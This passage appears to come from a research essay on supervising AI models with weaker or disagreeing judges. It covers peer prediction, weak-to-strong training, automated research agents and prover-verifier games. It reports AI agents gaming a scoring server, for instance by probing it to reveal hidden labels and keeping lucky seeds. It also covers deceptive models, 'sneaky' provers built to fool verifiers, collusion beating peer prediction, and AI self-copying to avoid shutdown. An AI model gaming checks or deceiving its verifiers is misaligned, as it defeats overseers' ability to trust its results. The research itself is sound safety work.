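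The formula fails when the ruled-out options are not a random sample of the wrong ones. Suppose specialists choose which option to reject, and prefer the obviously absurd ones. Suppose also that a model has 70% accuracy, and chooses the most tempting wrong option on the 30% of questions it gets wrong. If specialists reject that option one time in ten instead of one time in three, the model chooses a ruled-out option on only 3% of questions, and the formula gives an accuracy of 91%. If they always reject the tempting option, the formula gives 10%.

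Random assignment prevents this, as long as the specialists answer every question correctly. If each specialist wrongly rejects one in five cases that belong to their field, the model with 70% accuracy appears to have about 59%. Yin and colleagues point to existing corrections for such biased and noisy labels. They also acknowledge that some open-ended problems cannot be turned into a list of options. This seriously limits the method's use for explanations, although specialists could sometimes rule out parts of an explanation. In the researchers' example, engineers looking for the cause of a fault each confirm that it did not start in their component.

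### Rewarding honest answers

Experts can also hold back what they know. Someone who expects to be in the minority may go along with the majority, especially if nobody will ever learn the right answer. Peer prediction rewards honesty by comparing people's answers with one another. In 2004, Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a version called the Bayesian truth serum, which asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It scores each answer by

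ln(share of people who gave the answer / share that people predicted)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. People also earn points for accurate predictions.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. Suppose that 60% of people say yes if the true answer is no, and that 90% would say yes if the true answer were yes. Suppose also that everyone knows these rates, starts out thinking both cases equally likely, and treats their own hunch as evidence. By Bayes' rule, people who lean towards yes predict that 78% will say yes, and people who lean towards no predict 66%. The answers then earn these scores:

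| | Answering yes | Answering no |
|---|---|---|
| If Philadelphia is not the capital | −0.20 | +0.42 |
| If Philadelphia is the capital | +0.16 | −0.83 |
| What someone leaning towards yes should expect | +0.02 | −0.33 |
| What someone leaning towards no should expect | −0.12 | +0.17 |

Each person does best by answering honestly, even if they expect most people to disagree, because holding an opinion is evidence that it is more common than others suppose.

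The scoring is guaranteed to reward honesty only if everyone else is honest too, and if people start from the same background beliefs and differ only in their private evidence. Even when these conditions hold, people can honestly give wrong answers.

### When the majority is wrong

The same two questions can also help a supervisor choose an answer. In the example, 60% of people say yes, but on average they predict that 73% will. "No" is more popular than people expect, and it is correct. Prelec and colleagues call this the surprisingly popular answer. They prove that, with enough respondents who reason as in the example, this answer is always the best one that the available evidence supports. They also prove that no method can guarantee this from votes and confidence alone, because two questions with opposite answers can produce the same votes and confidence.

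The researchers tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no judgements, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions diagnosed by dermatologists and the market prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split, so their predictions added little information to the votes.

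The artworks show how a majority vote can lose knowledge that the panel has. Art professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, so they hesitate to price an unfamiliar one above that. A single professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each voter had already allowed for the rarity of expensive works, so the vote counted that fact repeatedly. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

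The rule does worse when the voters are language models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) used how often models' answers matched across many questions to estimate what each model would predict about the others. They proved that, under their assumptions, the rule favours the right answer less strongly on average than a majority vote does. For example, if two models always answer yes-or-no questions correctly and two others guess, the vote is tied whenever both guessers are wrong. The rule then picks the wrong answer, because the guessers agree less often than the reliable models do, which makes their agreement more surprising.

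Ai and colleagues obtained better results by weighting each model by its accuracy. If a model is right with probability x on questions with K options, and the models' errors are independent, the best weight is

w = ln[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)]

With four options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.3, one that is right 60% of the time gets 1.5, and one that guesses gets zero. Each model's accuracy can be estimated without an answer key, from the pattern of agreement between models. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, weighting the votes raised the combined accuracy of four models from 89.3% to 90.4%, slightly below the best single model's 91.0%. On questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong answer, accuracy rose from 17.2% to 24.8%. Some correct minority answers won because of the weights, but the combined answer to most of these questions was still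 wrong.

### Peer prediction for language models

These voting methods need a short list of options, whereas Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to complete written reasoning. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. If Aₛ is the answer under test and Aₜ is the answer to predict, the score is

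ln P(Aₜ | Aₛ) − ln P(Aₜ)

An answer that raises the estimated probability from 10% to 40% earns 1.39. The idea is that people who understand a problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while people who do not understand it cannot predict the right solution.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start from the same background beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher average reward. A weaker result holds when the models' beliefs differ, provided the pool of models is large and varied enough. Neither result covers models that collude.

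To test the method as a reward, the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model to deceive, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The second round of training restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, even though the model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a seven-billion-parameter judge restored less. Peer prediction training had little effect on models that had not learned to deceive, so the experiment shows that the method can recover truthful answers but doesn't show that it can teach a model to solve harder problems.

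Results depended heavily on the subject. Across topics, the correlation between average peer prediction score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' background beliefs differ more outside the sciences, which would break the assumption behind the proof. The method therefore has little support on questions in fields like philosophy and ethics, where a supervisor has few alternatives.

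It is also a poor guide to individual answers. Its best correlation with whether a single answer was correct was 0.19, and the correlation was negative with a seven-billion-parameter predictor. The researchers point out that even a good score tends to correlate weakly with a yes-or-no outcome.

Collusion is a practical problem too. In a group of four models with a seven-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two or more of the models were deceptive. With a much smaller predictor, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. Peer prediction also leaves open the wider question of whether judges agree because they are right or because they share the same error.

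### Predicting other forecasters

Some questions have answers that come too late to use. Even with ordinary forecasts, one tournament needed nine months to gather enough outcomes to tell skill from luck, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by rewarding forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to this method, ordinary scoring on real outcomes, or a control group. The first two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group.

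Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for agreeing with the expected consensus. It works if they expect one another to aim for accuracy, because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, the most accurate answer is then the natural one for everybody to converge on. But a forecaster who knows something the others do not has a reason to hide it. Someone who believes the chance is 40%, and expects everyone else to say 20%, scores best by saying 20%. The Bayesian truth serum would reward that person for answering 40% if that answer proved more common than expected. Reciprocal scoring suits questions on which forecasters have much the same evidence and need a reason to think hard about it.

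In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose extending reciprocal scoring to explanations by having forecasters predict how insightful others will find them. This would require few resources and work immediately, but the scores would reflect any biases readers have, such as the preference for long rationales that Karvetski and colleagues found.

### Forecasters who disagree about AI risk

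Experts can also work on their disagreement directly. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues define an adversarial collaboration as one in which scientists on opposite sides jointly design a decisive test. Participants do not often switch sides. In about 34% of answers to a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, respondents reported that someone's beliefs had changed. In 24% they reported no change, and in 41% they said it was complicated.

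The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to estimate the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, a question whose answer nobody knows. In spring 2023, the institute brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), and eleven domain experts worried about the risk. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments.

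The sceptics and the concerned group could each summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Their estimates of risk were also closer over longer periods. For severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the median was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group. The sceptics expected slower change, with AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450 rather than 2045, as the concerned group expected. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

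The participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their views of the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the two groups by only about 1.2 percentage points. Economic growth and most measures of AI capability were poor cruxes, although people often argue about them. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

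As the institute notes, there is probably no single question that would settle a disagreement this large, or people would already disagree less. Near-term results still provide some evidence about whose judgement to trust. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up to an earlier tournament found that superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to AI benchmark results that then occurred. This weakens an argument for low risk that depends on slow progress, though it does not show that the superforecasters underestimated the risk of catastrophe.

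### How far experts disagree about research

The AI risk study chose people because they disagreed. Reviewers of ordinary research also often disagree. In 2014 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 26% of them. Two committees accepting papers at random, at that year's rate of about 23%, would have disagreed on 35%. When the conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) estimated that rerunning the process would change about half the list of accepted papers.

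Cortes and Lawrence attribute half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. Seven years later, the scores of accepted papers did not correlate with their citation counts, though the scores of rejected papers did. The reviewers could recognise weak papers but not rank good ones. Karvetski and colleagues' marker score for forecasting rationales had the same limitation.

Experts have even less evidence when they judge an idea that nobody has tried. In a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, researchers in natural language processing rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly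 more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, which erased the model's earlier lead. Training a model on the first ratings would have rewarded ideas for sounding promising. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, because it appeared only after researchers carried out the ideas.

### When to train on the spread of opinion

Suppose seven of ten experts think an argument succeeds. A developer can train a model on the majority verdict or on all ten votes. If the reward is the Brier score against a randomly chosen vote, the model does best by answering 70%. That answer preserves the disagreement, but it predicts how an expert will vote, which may differ from the probability that the argument is sound.

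Whether to keep the spread in reviewers' scores depends on its cause. When reviewers differ because each one's score is noisy, averaging more reviewers gives a better label. But when they differ over values or the meaning of a term, the average may be a position that none of them holds. The working paper *Why They Disagree* sorts such cases in a useful way, by breaking arguments about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A model could learn to report the range of opinion on the moral premises, while a supervisor looks for evidence on the factual ones.

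Averaging the AI risk forecasts produces a number that represents neither group's view. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, but averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives 1.7%. The choice of formula affects the result more than anything the participants learned in eight weeks. A model trained to give both groups' estimates, with the assumptions that lead to each, would be more useful to someone making a decision.

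Expert disagreement is hardest to use when the minority is right. The surprisingly popular rule can identify a correct minority when the majority does not realise that others know something it does not, as in the Philadelphia example. The rule cannot help once both sides know how opinion divides, because then no answer is more popular than people predict. The two groups in the AI risk study had spent weeks learning each other's views, so a better way of counting their votes would not show which group was right. A supervisor would have to examine the arguments themselves or wait for the cruxes to resolve.

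## The case for supervising strong models with weaker judges

People who supervise very capable models will often understand the subject less well than the model does. Supporters of weak supervision think it can still work, because a strong model may already represent the right answer internally. The supervisor then only has to indicate what the model should report, without teaching it anything new, and flawed labels may be good enough for that. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that can write complicated code. Such a model should also represent, at least roughly, whether its code does what the user asked, even if the supervisor cannot understand the code.

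Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested the idea by putting a small model in the human's place. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do, which they call the ceiling. The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

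PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

PGR also counts what the student could already do before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a one-billion-parameter model that scored 43.1% on general knowledge questions to supervise a thirteen-billion-parameter model. The larger model scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on the weak labels and 81.2% after training on correct ones. Its PGR was 0.83 after training on the weak labels, but it would have been 0.81 without any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the student's score before training, and by that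 measure the weak labels produced only 12% of the possible gain.

### How a student can outdo its teacher

Suppose a weak supervisor labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable by counting cheerful words, and so gets the sarcastic ones wrong. A large language model trained on these labels already has a concept of whether a reviewer liked a film. That concept fits most of the labels, so training may strengthen it, and the model will then read sarcasm correctly. But counting cheerful words fits all of the labels, so the model may learn to do that instead. The result depends on which it learns more easily.

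Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language tasks, including questions about ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR was near zero with the weakest supervisors and above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. On the third task, predicting which of several ChatGPT replies people preferred, the PGR was about 0.1 and almost never exceeded 0.2. This result is the least encouraging for supervising explanations, because judging a written reply is more like judging an explanation than choosing a chess move is.

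If weak supervision works by drawing out existing knowledge, it should fail on models that don't have that knowledge yet. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on 471 snapshots of two seven-billion-parameter models, saved at successive points during pre-training. They trained each snapshot on a one-billion-parameter model's labels of whether replies were helpful or harmless. The earliest snapshots did worse than this supervisor. Later ones did better, and performance rose with further pre-training before levelling off. Snapshots did best when a linear classifier could already read the right answer from their internal activity. On one dataset, how well the classifier could do this accounted for about 90% of the variation in the trained snapshots' performance.

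The levelling off and the early failures fit the theory well. The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the student could only read out what was already in each snapshot. Yao and colleagues kept the snapshots fixed and trained just a linear layer on top of each one.

### Nine automated researchers

The weak results on preference data left a lot of room for better methods, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found some. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, as the weak teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion, as the student. They built three datasets of two-way choices: which of two chat replies people prefer, whether a solution to a mathematics problem is right, and whether a program is right. Each dataset has an ordinary test set and a second one made from different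 or harder material.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat data and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and a vague starting suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The agents designed and ran their own experiments, shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR. They reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

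The agents did worse without the starting suggestions. They soon converged on a few similar ideas, and their best score was a little under three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Prescribing a fixed workflow also hurt their performance.

Most of the winning methods combine the weak labels with an estimate of the labels the strong model would give on its own. One clear example, which Wen and colleagues call EM Posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78. It has five steps on the chat data.

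1. The program asks the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. The average answer gives a starting probability that reply A is better.
2. It records how confident the weak teacher was, how much the strong model's answer varied between wordings, and whether the two models agreed.
3. It uses these features to estimate how often the teacher errs on examples of each kind.
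4. It combines the strong model's probability with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule, which gives a corrected probability for each example.
5. It trains the student on the corrected probabilities, then repeats the estimates with the trained student's predictions in place of the untrained model's. It does this twice.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, and the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is barely reliable on such examples, choosing B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is, the corrected probability for A is

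(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

The program largely overrides the teacher's label. If the teacher instead chooses B 90% of the time when B is better and only 10% of the time when A is better, the same calculation gives 0.21, so the teacher's label determines the result.

The third step estimates the teacher's error rates without correct labels. The program chooses the rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable, given the strong model's probabilities for each answer. This works only if those probabilities carry some information about the truth. If they were all 50%, the program couldn't distinguish a teacher who was usually right from one who was usually wrong.

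### Transfer and cheating

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' best methods from the chat data on the other two datasets, retuning only the settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the best human-tuned result on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's answers before training, which were much worse for code.

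They then tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data on which replies people find helpful. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but the technical account shows that it was the one with a PGR of 0.78, so nobody has reported how the 0.97 method does at that scale. Wen and colleagues attribute the result to the first step, in which they asked the base model to choose between A and B in a single word and its preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that letting it reason first would help, but had not tried it.

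The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests. They also worked out which model had written each program, and which models were usually right.
- Some trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built the next round on it.
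- Some changed a single prediction, resubmitted and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden label.

Anthropic found and disqualified such entries, but none of the researchers had predicted them. The second test sets didn't reliably expose the tricks, because the same patterns held in the harder mathematics and code. Even entries that used no tricks benefited from unlimited submissions, which let the agents choose methods partly by their test scores. The results on mathematics and code are therefore better estimates of what the methods can do than the 0.97.

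A more basic limit is that the server needed correct labels to calculate PGR. A developer with no answer key couldn't run this search and would have to use a method found on questions with known answers, so how well the method transfers matters more here than the record score. Results on a related problem are somewhat encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce faults such as deception and flattery, and the best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But those agents were also improving a score on benchmarks with known targets.

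### Training solutions that a weaker judge can check

All these experiments supervise labels, so the student learns to choose the better reply or mark a solution as wrong, but not to explain its choice. *DC-W2S* (2026) comes a little closer to supervising explanations by using unreliable labels to train a model that scores individual steps of biological reasoning. The prover-verifier game, a training method, is the most direct attempt to use weaker judges to improve the explanations themselves.

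In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems using outcome supervision, rewarding it only for right answers. Its scores rose, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate.

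The game adds a much smaller model, the verifier, which reads a solution and estimates whether it is correct. The large model, the prover, plays two roles. In the helpful role it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role it tries to write wrong ones that the verifier accepts. An ideal result has two properties, both borrowed from the theory of interactive proofs:

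- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are always correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Real models can only approximate these. In each round of training, the researchers first train a new verifier to rank correct solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds, and then train the prover against it. If the verifier gives a solution an above-average score, that score is added to the prover's reward when the solution suits its role and subtracted when it does not. The prover loses one point for any solution with a below-average score, even a correct one. This last rule discourages the helpful prover from writing correct solutions that the verifier cannot follow.

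After several rounds, the sneaky prover needed longer training to find solutions that fooled the verifier, and the errors it planted became subtler. The helpful prover solved more problems, and people given 45 seconds judged its solutions faster and more accurately than in earlier rounds, although nobody had trained the model on human judgements. Sneaky solutions that were harder for the verifier to catch seemed harder for people to catch too, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this last result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

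In this experiment, the verifier had to be weaker than the prover it judged, but not by too much. Verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training computation gave similar results. One with a ten-thousandth made training unstable. One as large as the prover failed to become robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

Training a model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax." The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only for right answers.

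### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they were using the same text both to work out an answer and to explain it. A model still working out an answer may need false starts and shorthand that are useless to a reader. They suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to write up the result.

Kim and Lee (2026) built this version in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver only to get right answers, then leave it unchanged. A translator rewrites each finished solution in a form the verifier can check, and it earns a reward only if it keeps the solver's answer. A second, sneaky translator receives the correct answer and tries to write a convincing argument for a different one. The verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones in both translators' work.

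They also changed the definition of completeness. The verifier still has to accept the translator's correct solutions, but the system no longer has to get every problem right. This makes more sense because a model can explain its correct answers clearly while getting other problems wrong.

The experiment used two older open models, Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier, on 16,000 school mathematics problems.

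| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so making solutions checkable barely reduced accuracy. The 22.3% probably overstates the advantage over the ordinary game, because the single prover had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first. Kim and Lee accept that this may have caused much of its loss in accuracy. They did not test whether people find the translations easier to check, and report only that the translations became shorter and better structured.

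Decoupling has a drawback that the accuracy figures don't measure. Kim and Lee call their translator faithful when it keeps the solver's answer, which is a much weaker property than describing how the solver reached it. If the solver reduced 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes, the translator could show a correct division instead, and the reader would never learn of the faulty method. The translator also has to keep the solver's wrong answers, which made up 43% of the test. On those problems it has to argue for something false, and the user depends entirely on the verifier to reject the argument.

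### The games need an answer key

Both games use known answers throughout training. The verifier learns from solutions that a program has marked right or wrong, and the prover's reward depends on the same marks. Kim and Lee's sneaky translator receives the correct answer itself. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the method will be less useful where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect.

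They also ran a version that suggests what happens when the prover is not rewarded for correctness. Its reward was only the verifier's score, as it would be if a developer could reward only what a judge finds convincing. In the early rounds the prover learned to convince the verifier with wrong solutions, and the researchers stopped each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. They then used the known answers to retrain the verifier on the solutions that had fooled it. Over several rounds the verifiers became harder to fool, and some of the larger ones withstood the entire training. People did not become noticeably better at judging the solutions, though this result also comes from the flawed pilot study. Without the known answers, a developer would not have known when to stop and could not have corrected the verifier.

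Kirchner and colleagues suggest two ways around this but tested neither. One is to train on questions with known answers and hope that the model also learns to write checkable solutions to other questions. The other is to replace the correct answers with signals such as consistency. Even a well-trained prover would still have human readers, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people can misjudge even a check prescribed for them, and that an honest model may fail to answer a legitimate question. The theory behind the games assumes that neither happens.

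### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Critics of weak supervision point out that the training objective rewards the student for predicting what the supervisor would say, including its errors. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the student would reproduce the supervisor exactly, so the PGR would be zero. In the film example, the student would end up counting cheerful words.

Burns and colleagues found signs of this in their results. Their students agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on the preference data, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Yao and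 colleagues saw the same rise and slow decline in simulations. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large studies of language models in which adding more examples labelled by the weak supervisor eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

Supporters' first reply is that larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them. A small model's errors may be hard for a large model to learn. The result is surprising, but it may not extend to human supervisors. As Burns and colleagues note, models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so future models will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the person's mistakes. Imitating a human supervisor could therefore be much easier than imitating a small language model.

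Burns and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and strongest student, the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, and the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The term helped little or did harm when supervisor and student were close in ability. It also reinforces the student's existing predictions, so it helps only where those are better than the labels. Unsupervised elicitation, which uses no outside labels, has the same limitation.

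Another reply is to throw out the bad labels before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the chance that a weak teacher's answer is right, based on the teacher's internal activity as it finishes the answer. They trained the network on one set of questions with known answers, applied it to other sets, and kept only the labels it rated most likely to be right. On general knowledge questions, the thirteen-billion-parameter student scored 74.7% when trained on unfiltered labels, 80.9% on filtered labels, and 81.2% on correct labels. In five of eight pairings of teacher and student, the researchers could not distinguish the results of training on filtered labels from those of training on correct ones. In another pairing, the filtered labels gave better results.

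The mathematics results are harder to interpret. A teacher that solved only 4% of the test problems raised an eight-billion-parameter student from 18.9% to 26.0% without any filtering. Filtering added 0.6 points, and training on correct labels gave 27.4%. Since such a poor teacher did nearly as well as correct labels, most of the gain probably came from practice at the task and little from the labels. That fits the idea that training draws out existing ability, but it is no reason to trust the teacher's judgement.

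The filter also has to be trained on questions with known answers in the same format as its task. A filter trained on one multiple-choice test still worked on another, but it lost much of its value on chess. Nobody has a large set of philosophical arguments marked right or wrong to train a filter on.

The errors that matter are the ones the student inherits, and these can't be read off the supervisor's accuracy. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for a simple class of students that learn by linear methods. In the clearest case, the student can represent some patterns in the data and not others, and it ignores any part of the supervisor's error that it cannot represent. Its average squared error is then

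student's error = A + inherited part of the supervisor's error

where A is the error it would make even with correct labels. Suppose A is 2 and the supervisor's error is 5, made up of one pattern worth 4 and another worth 1. If the student can represent only the smaller pattern, its error is 3, and it beats the supervisor. If it can represent only the larger one, its error is 6, and it does worse. Two equally accurate supervisors can thus have opposite effects on the same student.

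This result explains both sides of the evidence. Small models may make many mistakes that large models filter out, which would produce the high PGRs. But a person's mistakes about a difficult argument may be ones that a model trained on human writing represents very well. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) adds that most studies assume clean data, but in practice the teacher and the examples it labels often share systematic biases.

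Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data cannot in general show which case applies. In one of their examples, two different sets of correct answers are consistent with the same inputs and the same answers from the supervisors. Training on a particular supervisor leaves the student's error 1 higher than the supervisor's under one set and 3 lower under the other. No amount of unlabelled data or extra training can tell the two apart, but a modest number of correct labels can. With m supervisors to choose between, the labels have to determine at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is. Where no such labels exist, the supervisor would have to use labels from easier questions and hope that the student inherits the same kinds of error on the hard ones.

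## Does agreement show truth or shared error?

Several of these methods treat agreement, whether among many judges or among one model's answers, as a sign of truth. Suppose nine judges vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right about 90% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time if they all make the same errors, perhaps because they learned from the same mistaken textbook.

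The difference is larger when the vote is unanimous. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, nine independent votes for "yes" raise the odds to about 2,000 to 1. If the judges share all their errors, the same votes raise the odds to only 7 to 3, and the supervisor cannot tell from those votes which case applies.

Most real panels fall somewhere in between. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, averaging n judges is only as precise as averaging this many independent ones:

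n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.25, nine judges are worth three independent ones, and even a thousand are worth fewer than four.

### Training a model on its own majority answer

The best evidence that agreement tracks truth comes from experiments that use agreement as a reward. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions it has to answer, without access to the correct answers. Each round has four steps.

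1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question.
2. A program takes the most common final answer as the label.
3. Each of 32 sampled solutions earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it does not.
4. Training makes the rewarded solutions more likely, and the updated model votes in the next round.

The table shows the average accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

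| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hard competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (easier competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 (mixed mathematics problems) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

On MATH-500, the model improved almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers to the same questions. After training, a smaller model's average accuracy on AMC was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its majority vote before training. The results were different on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, where the change across six models ranged from −1.4 to +4.9 points. One possible reason is that wrong answers coincide more often on multiple-choice questions than in open-ended mathematics.

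On AIME, the majority answer was initially correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to "lucky hits", in which a wrong answer correctly receives a reward of 0 because it differs from the wrong majority answer. These were common because the model's wrong answers were so scattered. The 92% is less impressive given that the model got only about 13% of its answers right. Giving every answer a reward of 0 would have been about 87% accurate and taught the model nothing.

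Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a better explanation. Each training step calculates how each question's rewards would change the model, adds up the changes for hundreds of questions and applies the total. A question's own rewards account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, so a wrong label does little harm by itself. The changes from wrong labels mostly cancel out if they are in unrelated directions, while those from correct labels add up. But if the wrong labels all push the model in the same direction, adding more questions does not help, just as adding judges does not help when they share their errors.

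Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing the direction of the total change under various rewards with its direction under correct labels. In the last column below, 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions. Sampling error can push estimates slightly above 1.

| Reward | Rewards that were wrong | Match with the correct direction |
|---|---|---|
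| Correct labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, some flipped according to response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| More flipped at random | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| More flipped according to response length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
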